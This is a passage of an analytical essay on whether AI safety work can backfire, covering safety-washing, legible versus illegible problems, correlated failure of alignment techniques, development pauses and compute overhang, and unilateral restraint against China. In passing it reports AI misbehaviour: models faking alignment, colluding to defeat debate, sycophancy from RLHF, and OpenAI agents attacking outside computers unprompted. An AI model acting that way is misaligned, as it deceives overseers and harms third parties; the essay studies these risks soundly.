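The harm is mainly wasted effort, unless researchers adopt whatever raises the score. Ren and colleagues think this has happened in scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. They argue that many of its methods now serve to improve performance in mathematics and question answering, though they don't measure how often this happens. The newest models they tested date from spring 2024, so the correlations they found between safety scores and capability may have changed. They propose publishing each new safety test with its correlation with capability, which would take little effort. Funders could then favour problems such as sycophancy, which seems to get worse as models become more capable.

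### Problems that executives can see

Research can also bring dangerous AI closer without making any model more capable. *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025), by Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography, explains how. Dai calls a safety problem legible if company leaders and policymakers understand it well enough that they are unlikely to allow an AI system into use until somebody solves it. The risk that a model will help terrorists build biological weapons is a legible problem. An illegible problem is so obscure or hard to grasp that leaders and policymakers may well allow the system into use anyway. Dai's examples in *Problems I've tried to legibilize* include the risk that AI systems will be too poor at philosophy to help with safety research or to avoid catastrophic philosophical mistakes later.

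Dai argues that solving legible safety problems, the ones decision-makers already recognize, removes a reason to delay deploying AI and so leaves less time to solve the illegible ones, which they overlook. Dai concludes that work on legible problems has low or even negative expected value for preventing an existential catastrophe, and that researchers should put most of their effort into making illegible problems legible.

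Suppose a model has a visible flaw that would add 3 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe if its developer released it unrepaired. Outside researchers can repair the flaw two months sooner than the developer could alone, and each month of delay would cut the risk from hidden problems by 1 point. The researchers lower the risk by 3 points if the developer would have released the model unrepaired, but raise it by 2 points if the developer would have waited for a repair, because the model comes out two months sooner. By the break-even rule, their work lowers the risk on average only if the chance that the developer would have released the model unrepaired is above 40 per cent. The case for helping a developer with visible problems is therefore weaker when the developer is more careful.

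Several commenters on Dai's essay doubted that leaders wait at all for visible problems to be solved. One recalled that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, had called itself "MechaHitler". The pauses at Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026 fit Dai's assumption better, but both lasted only weeks. Unless leaders would wait much longer for a harder repair, solving visible problems shortens the wait by only weeks.

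John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, distrusted the form of the argument, in which a plainly good act becomes bad because other people respond badly to it. Dai answered that the usual case against making AI more capable has the same form, since a capable system does harm only if somebody deploys it too soon or fails to secure it. Wentworth worried instead that fixing visible problems often makes hidden ones worse. His main example was RLHF, because training a model to please its raters can teach it to produce answers that merely look good. Human feedback can't fully explain sycophancy, a possible example of this, because Ren and colleagues found almost the same link between sycophancy and capability in models without chat training (−65.6 per cent) as in models with it.

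There are two better replies to Dai. The first is that researchers sometimes have to solve a visible problem before they can tackle a hidden one, which is how Dai summarises Christiano's defence of RLHF. Dai would respond that some hidden problems need no such preparation and are safer to work on. The second is that AI can also do damage during training or testing, before anyone decides whether to release it, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked outside computers. Research that prevents such accidents does good even if it brings the release forward.

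Dai's argument also depends on who can see a problem. Many of the problems alignment researchers study are obvious to them but not to a chief executive or a minister, so some researchers are already doing what he recommends.

### When several safeguards fail together

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, described another danger in an October 2025 interview that DiGiovanni excerpts in *Quotes: Recent discussions of backfire risks in AI safety*. People might get so excited about an alignment technique that they drop an approach that would have worked. Or the technique might work well enough to give them "a false sense of security", so that they move on to other things.

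Developers often answer that they use several techniques, so that one can catch what another misses. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Leonard Dung and Florian Mai show how much the benefit depends on whether the techniques fail independently. If ten techniques each have a 10 per cent chance of failing, and the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion. If they always fail together, it is still 10 per cent. Intermediate cases can be nearly as bad. If some condition that defeats all ten has a 5 per cent chance of occurring, adding an eleventh technique with the same weakness can't bring the overall risk below 5 per cent.

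Dung and Mai compared seven safety techniques under seven conditions, such as sudden jumps in capability, AI systems that collude, and models that learn early in training to pretend to be aligned. RLHF, its variant with AI raters, and weak-to-strong generalization (using a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model) all fit easily into the way companies already build models. But these three also had the most weaknesses in common, since five of the seven conditions could defeat all of them. A company that used all three would therefore get little more protection than it would from one.

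Other pairs of methods share fewer weaknesses. In a debate, two AI systems argue opposing sides before a human judge. This may expose a model that is only pretending to be aligned, but it fails if the debaters collude, and nobody has yet shown that it works in a leading model. Representation engineering finds and adjusts the patterns inside a model that correspond to ideas such as honesty. Collusion doesn't affect it, though a model that learned to deceive early enough might fool it. By Dung and Mai's ratings, the only condition that could defeat both methods is that the model behaves well in training and then applies what it learned in dangerous ways elsewhere.

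These ratings are judgements rather than test results, and Dung and Mai call them exploratory. They also rate a technique called iterated amplification inconsistently. Their summary table shows it as having no weakness to deception or collusion, but they write in the text that it may be prone to both. The general point about shared weaknesses still holds, because it follows from the arithmetic and from companies applying the cheap techniques in similar ways.

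There is little evidence on whether developers take more risks because of such techniques. Ren and colleagues complain that Google DeepMind and others cite results from a bias test as evidence of safety, although its scores have a 76.8 per cent correlation with general ability. This could mislead people inside a company as well as its customers. Christiano thought people who worried about RLHF had too much faith in what developers would do without it. He argued that developers would have tried "a thousand other hacks" rather than stopped to look for a deeper solution. That is plausible for a commercial company with a product to ship, but less so for one that has promised not to release a model until it can show the model is safe, because false evidence might then allow the release.

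### The doomed climber

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, go further and argue that safety measures can do harm even when they work. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. Chalk would make each move safer, but it would also let her climb higher before the fall, so a friend who wanted her to live would refuse. The three philosophers think that AI may be in the same position, and give four premises:

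1. AI is certain to suffer a safety failure. They define failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful you expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse you should expect the world to be.
3. With safety measures, you should expect AI to be more powerful when it first fails.
4. You shouldn't do something if you expect it to make things go worse.

Together, these claims imply that nobody should provide the safety measures. The argument doesn't apply to sterilising surgical instruments or locking a front door, because neither precaution leads to something more dangerous later.

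The argument depends mostly on its first premise. Suppose that without a certain safety measure, an AI system fails early and kills 100,000 people. With the measure, it runs safely until it is much more powerful, then fails and kills a million. If failure is certain, the measure leads to 900,000 more deaths. If the measure instead has a probability *q* of preventing failure for good, the expected number of deaths is (1 − *q*) × 1,000,000, which is less than 100,000 only if *q* is above 90 per cent.

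This partly supports the philosophers. On these figures, a measure with an even chance of preventing failure altogether would still be a bad bet, so pointing out that failure isn't certain doesn't answer their argument. The required *q* also rises with the size of the later disaster. It is 99.9 per cent at 100 million deaths, and if the potential damage has no limit, it has to be arbitrarily close to 100 per cent.

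Optimists hope that safety will improve faster than danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues raise three objections. First, every safety measure depends on fallible people and equipment. Second, near-perfect safety takes very fine control, whereas destruction does not. Third, even if AI helped to make itself safer, a brief lapse would be enough for disaster, and the later it came, the worse it would be. But imperfect safety does not make failure inevitable. A constant risk of 1 per cent a year leads to failure eventually, with a 63 per cent chance of it within a century. If the risk starts at 1 per cent and halves every year, the total chance of failure stays below 2 per cent. So the first premise holds only if the yearly risk stops falling or falls too slowly, which the three objections make plausible but do not establish.

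Those who favour mitigation accept that AI will fail but want to limit the damage. The philosophers reply that limiting damage faces the same obstacles as preventing it and is harder still, because deaths cannot be reversed. They also argue that mitigation can make the timing of failures more variable. If damage rises steeply with AI's power, the extra damage from later failures would then exceed the damage avoided when failures come earlier.

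The third reply, which they call holism, is that the first failure isn't all that matters. Some holists think the benefits of AI will outweigh even a catastrophe, and the philosophers call that a gamble. Others ask what happens afterwards. The calculation above assumed that the early failure ended the danger, but people might rebuild the system and carry on to the larger disaster. Let *r* be the probability that they do, and assume that the larger disaster would end AI development either way. Expected deaths without the safety measure are then 100,000 + *r* × 1,000,000, and the *q* that the measure needs falls accordingly:

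| Chance that people carry on to the larger disaster after the early failure | Chance of preventing failure that the measure needs |
|---|---|
| 0% | 90% |
| 25% | 65% |
| 50% | 40% |
| 90% | 0% |

In the last row, the measure is worth having even if it never prevents the larger disaster, because it prevents the smaller one. The argument therefore works only if early failures make people stop and later failures are inevitable. Cappelen and colleagues consider it somewhat naive to think that only a severe failure would end AI development for good, but admit they have no decisive argument against the idea. The attacks by OpenAI's agents, which killed nobody, led to pauses of weeks and then more training. A failure that killed thousands would surely provoke a stronger response, but perhaps not a permanent one.

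Kate Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, has criticised a related idea in a different paper, which Cappelen and Hawthorne wrote with Goldstein and which favours accidents over careful reflection as a route to a ban on dangerous AI. In her reply, she objects that nobody can arrange for an accident to be severe enough to provoke a ban but not so severe that it threatens humanity's survival. She adds that a regulator who deliberately kept safety rules weak in the hope of such an accident would be using the accident's victims as a mere means to protect others. Her third objection is that some dangers build up without any early failure to warn people. Before the financial crisis, for example, banks ran down their cash reserves for years, but they could borrow from one another when they ran short, so no failure led to stricter rules. All three objections also apply to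 withholding the climber's chalk.

Dung and Mai agree with Cappelen and colleagues that fallible people and equipment limit how reliable any safety technique can be. But they draw the opposite conclusion, that developers should combine techniques that fail in different conditions.

The philosophers accept that some safety measures could help. They grant that fixing handles to the rock could be a great idea, because although the climber would get higher, she could also grab one as she fell. Strict limits on which outside computers an AI system can reach are similar, because they make an accident less likely and also reduce the damage if one happens. A technique that only makes a model reliable enough to be given more power is more like chalk, which helps the climber get higher but doesn't help her once she falls.

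## Does a pause lead to a sudden jump in capability when it ends?

In a pause, companies would stop making AI more powerful until safety techniques are ready. Supporters hope this would give researchers time to find out how existing models go wrong, and governments time to write rules. Critics reply that a pause may only delay progress, which would then come in a sudden jump. Chipmakers would keep making chips during the pause, so once it ended AI companies could train much larger models than before. They would skip the intermediate models that might have shown what was about to go wrong.

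A pause works as intended if researchers use the time well and can keep up with development when it restarts, but it could do harm if they learn little and companies restart all at once.

### How compute piles up

Most proposals for a pause would stop only the training of models above a certain size. Chip factories would keep running, companies would keep buying chips to serve their customers, and researchers would keep finding ways to get more out of each chip. When the pause ended, companies could move this accumulated compute, or overhang, to training.

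Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, assumes that an AI company's compute doubles every six months, so the company has four times as much after a year's pause. The compute used to train AI models has grown at about this rate since the early 2010s, but partly because companies have spent more each year. Nora Belrose, in her case against a pause, counted only the growth in how much compute a given sum buys, which doubled every two and a half years between 2006 and 2021. At that rate, the same money buys 16 times as much compute after ten years but only about a third more after one. The rest of the fourfold increase has to come from companies raising their spending on chips during the pause.

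*Against "argument from overhang risk"* disputes that a pause would lead to a sudden jump, arguing that if nobody could train larger models, investors would put less money into chips, factories and research, and fewer people would enter the field. Commenters on the essay replied that customers would still want the existing models, and that Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, also sells to gamers. One commenter multiplied the gains he expected in chips, algorithms and spending over a three-year pause, and concluded that the first training run afterwards could effectively be 32,000 times larger. His figure assumes that everything except training continues at full speed, which is hard to believe over three years but more plausible over one, because chipmakers commit to factories and designs long in advance.

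In Gan's model, the speed of research rises with the square root of compute, so four times the compute only doubles that speed.

### When a jump would follow

*Cruxes for overhang*, a post from AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, gives two necessary conditions for a jump. The restriction must end suddenly, or companies must find a way around it. Developers must also be able to catch up to where they would have been without it.

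How far companies could catch up after a pause depends on why progress takes time. If a model's ability depends only on the compute and algorithms available at the time, a company that has waited a year can go straight to the model it would have had without the pause. If each model depends on experience with the previous one, the company resumes where it stopped, a year late. AI Impacts expects the answer to be somewhere in between. Engineers probably handle a very large training run better if they did one a tenth of the size the year before. Models also help companies build their successors by speeding up research, bringing in revenue and attracting staff, and a pause would weaken all of these effects.

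The answer also affects the common complaint that pausing gives away a company's lead. A company that could catch up fully after a pause would soon recover its lead, but its capability would jump, while one that could only carry on from where it stopped would lose its lead without a jump. Critics who predict that a year's pause would cause both a lost year and a year's jump are therefore counting the same year twice, although it could cause a loss of half a year and a jump of half a year.

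A restriction could end suddenly if it expired, a court struck it down, or a rival's breakthrough frightened a government into repealing it. But governments more often replace a ban with something milder. In 1974 the American National Academy of Sciences called a halt to experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. A conference at Asilomar in California ended the halt a year later, but scientists then had to follow strict guidelines, and the rules are still tighter than they were before the halt.

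### What happened to other technologies

Jeffrey Heninger looked for overhangs in the history of technology by searching several hundred graphs for a steady trend, then a halt caused by something outside the technology, and then unusually fast growth back towards the trend. Only the land speed record fitted this pattern. It rose steadily until 1939, when the Second World War turned industry to other work, and then barely rose until 1963. Engineers had meanwhile developed jet engines for military aircraft. Once private buyers could get these engines, someone put one in a car, and the record rose rapidly for two years before stalling again just short of the old trend.

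Other cases look less like an overhang on closer inspection. Progress in fibre-optic cables stalled and then caught up, but it stalled because the next generation needed three improvements at once. Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it, which doesn't suggest that 13 years of manufacturing progress had suddenly made alcohol much cheaper. Supporters of nuclear power say lighter regulation could cut the cost of building a reactor to a tenth of today's, back to its 1960s level. They don't expect it to fall to roughly a millionth, where the 1960s trend would have taken it by now.

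Heninger concludes that AI would probably resume at its old pace or more slowly. He gives three reasons: governments rarely lift a ban completely, investors and talented people leave a field that has been shut down, and chipmakers would have less reason to improve their chips if their AI customers had to stop. (Makers of record-breaking cars bought so few jet engines that their absence made no difference to engine design.)

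The main objection to Heninger's argument is that the technologies he studied had different bottlenecks from AI. Someone had to design a car that could survive a jet engine before the engine was any use in one. AI developers already have a method for turning more compute into better models, so they could use stockpiled compute much sooner. The several hundred graphs are also weaker evidence than they seem. Very few show a ban that was later lifted after a vital input had kept improving, so overhangs may be rare only because such bans are rare. Heninger's reasons are more convincing for a ten-year pause than for a ten-month one, which would give few investors or researchers time to leave.

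### State hazard and step hazard

Whether a jump would be dangerous is a separate question from whether it would happen. Gan measures the danger with the same monthly hazard as in his model of racing companies, and by catastrophe he means an irreversible loss of human control over AI. Monthly hazards add up, so a hazard of 0.01 a month gives a cumulative hazard of 0.12 over a year. The chance of a catastrophe given a cumulative hazard *H* is 1 − e^(−*H*), which is about 11 per cent in this example.

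Again he adds together state hazard, which comes from having a model in use, and step hazard, which comes from moving to a stronger one. If *F* is capability and *v* is the speed at which it rises, the hazard per month before any safety research is

*h*(*F*) + *k*(*F*)*v*,

where *h* is state hazard and *k* is the step hazard for each unit of capability gained. A company that goes twice as fast doubles its monthly step hazard but takes half as many months, so the total step hazard of the advance stays the same. Its total state hazard is cut in half.

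A pause removes step hazard, the risk from each advance in capability, but not state hazard, the risk that builds up over time at a given level of capability. If researchers learned nothing during the pause and a company then resumed at its old pace, the pause could only add danger. But a company with four times the compute would not have to resume at its old pace.

### A year's pause in which nobody learns anything

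Gan models a single company over the same 18 months as in his race model, from automated programming to AI that surpasses the best experts. The chance of catastrophe at full speed is again 75 per cent, which corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 1.386. Half of that is state hazard and half is step hazard. The danger rises steeply, and three quarters of it comes in the last three months.

Suppose the company pauses for the first 12 months and safety research achieves nothing. The model it has then is fairly harmless, with a state hazard of 0.00235 a month, so waiting adds 12 × 0.00235, or 0.028. The company's compute quadruples during the pause, and it restarts at twice its original speed. This advantage shrinks over time because the company would also have gained compute without pausing, but at the end it is still moving about 35 per cent faster than it would have been. It gets through 18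 months of progress in a little over 11 and finishes only 5.2 months later than it would have without the pause.

In this model, the pause reduces risk only because of the rapid catch-up that critics fear. By spending less time at each level of capability, the company avoids 0.201 of state hazard, mostly near the end, when its models are most dangerous to have in use. Step hazard doesn't change. Overall, the cumulative hazard falls by 0.173, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to about 70 per cent.

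A later pause reduces the risk after it ends by nearly as much as an earlier one, but the company has a more dangerous model in use during the pause. If the pause starts after month 12.8, the waiting adds more risk than the catch-up removes, so the overall risk goes up.

These figures depend on judgments. The starting figures are the AI Futures Project's, and Gan chose the even split between the two hazards and the square-root rule for illustration. He notes that the forecasting group Samotsvety put the risk of a takeover by misaligned AI at 25 per cent by 2100, and that AI researchers' median answers in surveys range from 5 to 10 per cent. A lower risk shrinks all the hazards in proportion, so the pause still helps, but by less. At 25 per cent, the pause lowers the risk by 2.7 percentage points instead of 4.7. If full-speed development takes 36 months, the reduction is 2.3 points.

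The steep rise in danger matters more than any of these numbers. If every model were equally dangerous while in use, hurrying through the last stages would have no special benefit, and the pause would only add 5.2 months of exposure.

### If speed itself is dangerous

The result also assumes that step hazard is proportional to speed, so that a given advance is equally dangerous whether it takes a week or a year. People who worry about an overhang reject this assumption. Belrose attributes almost all the risk of catastrophic misalignment to progress so fast that researchers can't test and repair one system before the next arrives. AI Impacts considers time most valuable near the end, when researchers can work with models that resemble the dangerous ones.

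Gan accepts that a fast catch-up could add risk if hazard rises more than proportionally with speed. Suppose doubling the speed quadruples the monthly step hazard, making each advance twice as dangerous. By his formulas, the catch-up then adds 0.287 of step hazard, which more than cancels the 0.201 it saves. The table compares this case with the original one and with a case where the company keeps to its old pace after the pause.

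| A 12-month pause at the start, with no progress in safety | Change in cumulative hazard | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| No pause | 0 | 75.0% |
| Fast restart, step hazard proportional to speed | −0.173 | 70.3% |
| Fast restart, step hazard rises with the square of speed | +0.114 | 77.7% |
| Restart at the old pace | +0.028 | 75.7% |

The pause does harm if step hazard rises with speed to a power greater than about 1.6. Nobody knows the real power, or whether a single power could describe the relationship. If researchers learn nothing during the pause, a critic who thinks rushed development is much more dangerous than steady development can reasonably expect a pause with a fast restart to backfire.

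### What researchers could learn

Belrose expects researchers to learn very little without new systems to test their ideas on. She writes that before GPT-3 in 2020, researchers had no general-purpose AI to study and spent their time on theory, philosophical argument and toy experiments. She considers most of that work useless or misleading, and expects a pause to bring back those conditions.

But the comparison with the years before 2020 is poor, because researchers then had no capable models to study, whereas in a pause they would keep the ones that exist. Belrose wrote in 2023 that developers could already align GPT-4 "pretty well", which would leave little to learn from it. Researchers can learn far more from 2026 systems, including agents that attack outside computers without being told to. They probably wouldn't run out of useful experiments after one year with the same models, though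 they might after several.

In Gan's scenario, a month of ordinary safety research removes 8.3 per cent of all later hazard. If the company puts all its compute into serving customers during a 12-month pause, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to about 63 per cent. If it instead moves the compute it had used for capability research into safety research, the chance falls to about 20 per cent. When safety research is only a quarter as productive, the chances are 69 per cent with the first option and 54 per cent with the second.

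The gap partly follows from Gan's inputs, so it is weaker support for using the pause for safety research than it looks. He chose the 8.3 per cent to match a guess by the AI Futures Project that strict safety rules would cut the risk from 75 to 40 per cent, and he represented those rules as a year's pause. The comparison is more useful for testing Belrose's argument. Suppose that safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of the 18 months because the models are better, and that half of what researchers learn at the start no longer applies by the end. A year's pause then works best at month 9.2, when it cuts the risk to 27 per cent, compared with 30 per cent for an immediate pause. So even if stronger models make research much more productive, pausing too early leaves the risk only 3 percentage points higher, as long as researchers can learn a reasonable amount from the models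 they have.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, also favours waiting for stronger models before pausing. He would move quickly until a company has artificial general intelligence, then pause before the company deploys it widely. Researchers could then test the system itself and even use it to speed up their work. He expects safety research to progress very rapidly for the first weeks or months, fast for about another year, and much more slowly after that. For a wide range of assumptions, he finds that the best pause lasts between a few months and a few years.

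This is compatible with Gan's warning about late pauses, because the two pauses stop different things. In Gan's pause, the company stops advancing but its current model remains in use, while Bostrom's pause keeps the new model out of general use. Bostrom's pause should remove much of the state hazard, but some would remain, because models can do harm before release, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked outside computers.

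Bostrom favors short pauses partly because he counts only the interests of people alive today. About 170,000 of them die every day, and he supposes that a successful superintelligence could extend people's remaining lives from 40 years to about 1,400. On those assumptions, even a very risky launch increases their life expectancy, and with each year of waiting, more of them die before they can benefit. He leaves out future generations, who would lose everything in a catastrophe but little from a delay. Someone who counts them too would accept a longer pause, but could still agree with him that researchers learn most in the first months with a new system.

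Bostrom includes an overhang in his list of ways a pause could do harm. One reader objected that a pause that ends in a rush is a failed pause, since a real one would also restrict chips and would end only when people agreed it was safe to continue. This describes well what supporters want, but it defends pausing by counting only the pauses that succeed, and people deciding whether to start one can't be sure it will succeed.

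### The pauses of 2026

The training pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic are much shorter than the one in Gan's scenario. If compute doubles every six months, it grows by about 5 per cent during OpenAI's pause of roughly two weeks and 17 per cent during Anthropic's six-week pause. By the square-root rule, that growth would speed up research by about 3 per cent and 8 per cent respectively.

OpenAI resumed training afterwards, but even if it fully caught up on two weeks' progress, the jump would be too small to distinguish from the ordinary differences between successive models. Anthropic's delay runs until January 2027, so its effects will take longer to appear. The delay may also leave little compute unused. One commenter suspected that the company would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. If so, its staff have kept learning from large models and its chips have stayed in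 use.

Both companies also chose when to stop and when to restart, while the rest of the industry kept buying chips and training models. The overhang argument is mainly about a restriction that covers everyone for a year or more and then ends on a fixed date, so the pauses of 2026 are weak evidence against a jump. They do show that a company can stop part of its training and restart it within weeks, so a loss of staff or skill is unlikely to slow the restart after a short pause.

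### Restarting slowly

The simplest way to prevent a jump is to lift the restriction in stages. AI Impacts suggests gradually raising the limit on the size of training runs, or replacing a fixed limit with safety tests for every large run, instead of letting the limit expire.

Suppose governments freeze the size of the largest training runs for a year while companies' compute quadruples. If the limit then doubles every six months, companies move at their old pace, but their largest runs stay at a quarter of the size they could manage, so companies remain tempted to cheat. To close the gap within two years, the limit would have to double every four months.

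Belrose objects that during any phase-out, the amount of compute that companies may legally use grows faster than it would have without the pause, and on these figures she is right. But a limit that doubles every four months instead of every six still gives researchers a series of intermediate models to test, which a fourfold increase overnight does not. Her doubt that governments would design a careful schedule and keep to it is a stronger objection, because the schedule would have to last for two years after the pause, when the pressure to abandon it may be greatest.

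A regulator could also limit the share of compute that goes into capability research. In Gan's scenario, a company whose compute has quadrupled needs only an eighth of it, instead of half, to progress at its old pace, which leaves plenty for safety research and customers. If safety research works as well as he assumes, a year's pause followed by a return to the old pace leaves a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe, against 20 per cent with a fast restart, because researchers have more time before the most dangerous models arrive. If safety research achieves nothing, the slow restart is worse than the fast one unless speed is disproportionately dangerous. Inspectors would struggle to enforce such a limit. They can tell training from serving customers, but a company could easily describe capability research as safety research.

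Limits on chip stocks would address the cause of the overhang, as well as a danger that a gradual restart does not. A commenter on the AI Impacts post pointed out that a company needs thousands of chips to train a large model but only a handful to run a copy of it. The more chips exist when a dangerous model appears, the more copies can run, however slowly developers reached that point. And if a large chip factory opens five years late, nobody can quickly make up the lost production.

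But as Belrose notes, governments would find chips harder to restrict than training runs because chips have so many other uses. Limiting them would also remove the extra compute that lets a company follow its old path while expanding its safety research. For a pause of about a year, a rising limit on training runs is probably enough. Limits on chip production make more sense for a pause of many years, because by then too much compute would have accumulated to release safely on any schedule a government could be trusted to keep.

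## Does slowing down alone hand the lead to a less careful rival?

Unilateral restraint means slowing or stopping development without a matching commitment from rivals. Unlike an industry-wide pause, which leaves developers in the same order, it may change who leads. Supporters hope that rivals will follow, or that the leader is far enough ahead to slow down without losing its lead. Critics expect the leader to fall behind a less careful rival, which would then build the same dangerous technology only slightly later.

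This argument against slowing down alone holds only if the rival is close behind, keeps going when the leader stops, is less careful than the leader, and gains something important by getting ahead. In 2026, most people who make the argument have China in mind.

### How close China is

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023. The gap has ranged from four to 14 months. Epoch counts from each model's public release. ChinaTalk would add about two months, because Anthropic and OpenAI often use their best models in-house before releasing them, while Chinese developers tend to release theirs quickly.

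Observers disagree about whether the gap is shrinking or growing. According to NDTV, Britain's AI Security Institute, which looked only at cyber tasks, estimated that Chinese open models were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten for most of 2025. By late November, Tom's Hardware suggested in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* that the gap could grow to nine months, because the United States had made it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips abroad and American developers had made their models harder to copy.

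The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reports a much smaller gap. Bloomberg Intelligence found the best Chinese model only 3 per cent behind on a test called LiveBench, scoring 81.1 against 83.4. But on the index that Tom's Hardware cites, the best Chinese model scores 47 and the best American one 65. A percentage gap depends heavily on how hard the test is, so the estimates in months are more useful for judging a pause. They mostly fall between four and nine, which supports the critics' argument because a year's pause would be longer than the lead.

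### What a follower loses when the leader stops

China might take longer than four to nine months to catch up, however, because Chinese developers learn from American ones. One way they do this is distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. The think tank IFP estimates that distillation alone saves Chinese developers about 6.5 months. ChinaTalk thinks followers benefit by more than that, because they can also buy specialised training data at a fraction of the original price and skip research directions that others have found useless.

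Chinese companies may not depend on distillation so heavily. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), an essay by someone who trains models at Zyphra, argues that copied answers mostly provide a starting point, and that the large gains come later, when a model practises on tasks whose results a computer can check. The writer thinks Chinese companies distil because it is cheap and could hire experts at home instead. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* argues that the benefit is very large for some abilities and small for others.

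Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*, however, argues that learning from the leader probably could not make up for a tenfold shortage of compute. Even a company that understood a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it. It is therefore uncertain how much China depends on American progress, but probably enough that an American halt would noticeably slow Chinese progress.

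Slowing only releases may hurt the leader even less. If American companies kept building but held each model back for another six months of safety tests, Chinese companies would also have to wait six months longer for material from those models. ChinaTalk expects this would preserve the real gap and might widen it.

### Would the rival carry on, and would it be careless?

Some critics also fear that a slowdown would drive research abroad. Qian reports that of 100 AI researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. Leading Chinese companies pay about an eighth as much as American ones and have too few chips for researchers to try out many ideas. But these figures come from years when American companies were racing, and a long pause would weaken two of the attractions of working at them, plentiful compute and work at the frontier. During a one-year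 pause, though, a company that paused alone would probably lose more people to other American companies than to Chinese ones.

Gao Wen's reply to the American appeals suggests that China would carry on if the United States slowed down. There is much less evidence that Chinese developers are less careful. They release models sooner after finishing them, which is some evidence because it leaves less time for testing. But the agents that attacked outside computers in 2026 belonged to OpenAI, an American company, and comparing the two countries' promises rather than what happens in their laboratories may only show differences in publicity.

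People also disagree about what the rival would gain by getting ahead. Some think the first country to build superintelligence will dominate the others, in which case even a brief Chinese lead could be disastrous. *Against racing to AGI* argues that racing is in nobody's interest, because cooperation could secure most of the benefits people expect from winning, at much lower risk. How much a temporary lead matters is important in the most detailed model of the problem.

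### A leader who stops and a follower who doesn't

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) adds a second country to his earlier model. As before, the leader's full-speed path takes 18 months and carries a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe from its own systems. The follower starts six months behind and never slows down. It learns about safety at half the leader's rate, which is Gan's assumption, not a measurement of any country.

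The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, the spread of the leader's knowledge. Diffusion closes about a tenth of the capability gap each month, so it slows as the gap narrows. When the leader halts, the follower soon has little left to copy and has to close the rest of the gap through its own research.

In a simplified version where the follower's own research has a constant speed, let *u* be the ratio of diffusion to own research at the moment the leader halts. The time the follower needs to catch up, divided by the leader's original lead in months, is

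(1 + *u*) ln(1 + *u*)/*u*.

When *u* is close to zero, this factor is close to 1, so a six-month lead lasts about six months. When diffusion is 3.9 times as large as own research, the factor is 2, so the same lead lasts 12 months.

Gan's main scenario assumes the 12 months, a figure he took from the AI Futures Project. He worked backwards from it and found that diffusion must supply 81 per cent of the follower's early progress. If followers depend less on the leader, as the Zyphra essay argues, the leader has less time. With diffusion at 41 per cent, the follower catches up in 7.6 months.

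In the main scenario, a leader that slows down without stopping needs to spend only about 0.9 per cent of its compute on capability research to stay ahead, instead of the usual half, because the follower's research is so slow. Near that minimum, however, its lead shrinks almost to nothing. Staying ahead is also a poor measure of safety, as Gan's results for different forms of restraint show.

| What the leader does while the follower races | Chance of catastrophe if the first country to finish ends the danger from both | Chance if the follower's danger continues |
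|---|---|---|
| Goes at full speed | 80% | 99% |
| Pauses for the first 12 months and gives the compute to safety research | 29% | 94% |
| Pauses for the first 12 months and gives the compute to customers | 71% | 96% |
| Spends 5% of its compute on capability and 25% on safety throughout | 41% | 86% |
| Keeps its monthly hazard below a ceiling | 97% | 99% |

### Why the timing matters

The ceiling lowers the chance of a catastrophe from the leader's own systems from 75 to 65 per cent but raises the global chance from 80 to 97 per cent, while the pause lowers both. A government that looked only at its own companies would consider the ceiling a success.

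A pause and a ceiling hold the leader back at different times. The pause comes at the beginning, when the models are weakest. The follower catches up after 12 months, but only at the level of automated programming, where its systems are still fairly harmless. The leader then restarts with the compute it has accumulated, regains its lead and finishes. A ceiling hardly restricts the leader at first, because the danger is low, but slows it near the end, where most of the danger lies. This gives the follower, which is not bound by the ceiling, time to catch up at a high level of capability and to run very dangerous systems with much less knowledge of how to control them.

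The total cumulative hazard is the sum of the two countries' hazards, so we can infer the follower's part from Gan's figures. It is about 0.22 in the full-speed race, about 0.12 with the early pause, and about 2.5 under the ceiling.

The ceiling would therefore reduce the risk by 10 percentage points if the follower posed no danger, but it increases the risk by 17 points with the follower racing. By the break-even rule, a leader should adopt such a ceiling alone only if the follower is more than 63 per cent likely to stop too. The early pause has no such threshold in this model, because it lowers the risk even if the follower never stops. This is a serious problem for the claim that all restraint by a single country backfires.

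Both results depend on what happens when the leader finishes. In the first column of figures, Gan assumes that the first country to reach the final level ends the danger everywhere, for example by using its AI to defend against the other country's systems. Delay near the final level is then especially harmful, because it prolongs the danger. In the second column, finishing first does not end the danger, and the follower continues until it finishes too. The pause then lowers the global risk only from 99 to 94 per cent. The ceiling does no visible harm here, but only because catastrophe is nearly certain with or without it.

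The most impressive figure, 29 per cent, assumes that the careful country wins and that its victory makes everyone safe. If the follower remains a danger, the risk depends mostly on how much the follower knows about safety. If it learns as fast as the leader does at full speed, the pause leaves a 62 per cent chance of catastrophe instead of 94. If it learns at half that rate but also adopts half of the leader's safety progress, the chance is 47 per cent. On these assumptions, a leader that pauses has a strong reason to publish what it learns about safety so that its rival can use it too.

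The benefit is also smaller if progress is slower. When the full-speed path takes 36 months, the best single-country pause starts after about 15 months and leaves a 49 per cent chance of catastrophe, compared with 87 per cent in a race.

### What an agreement adds, and why it runs down

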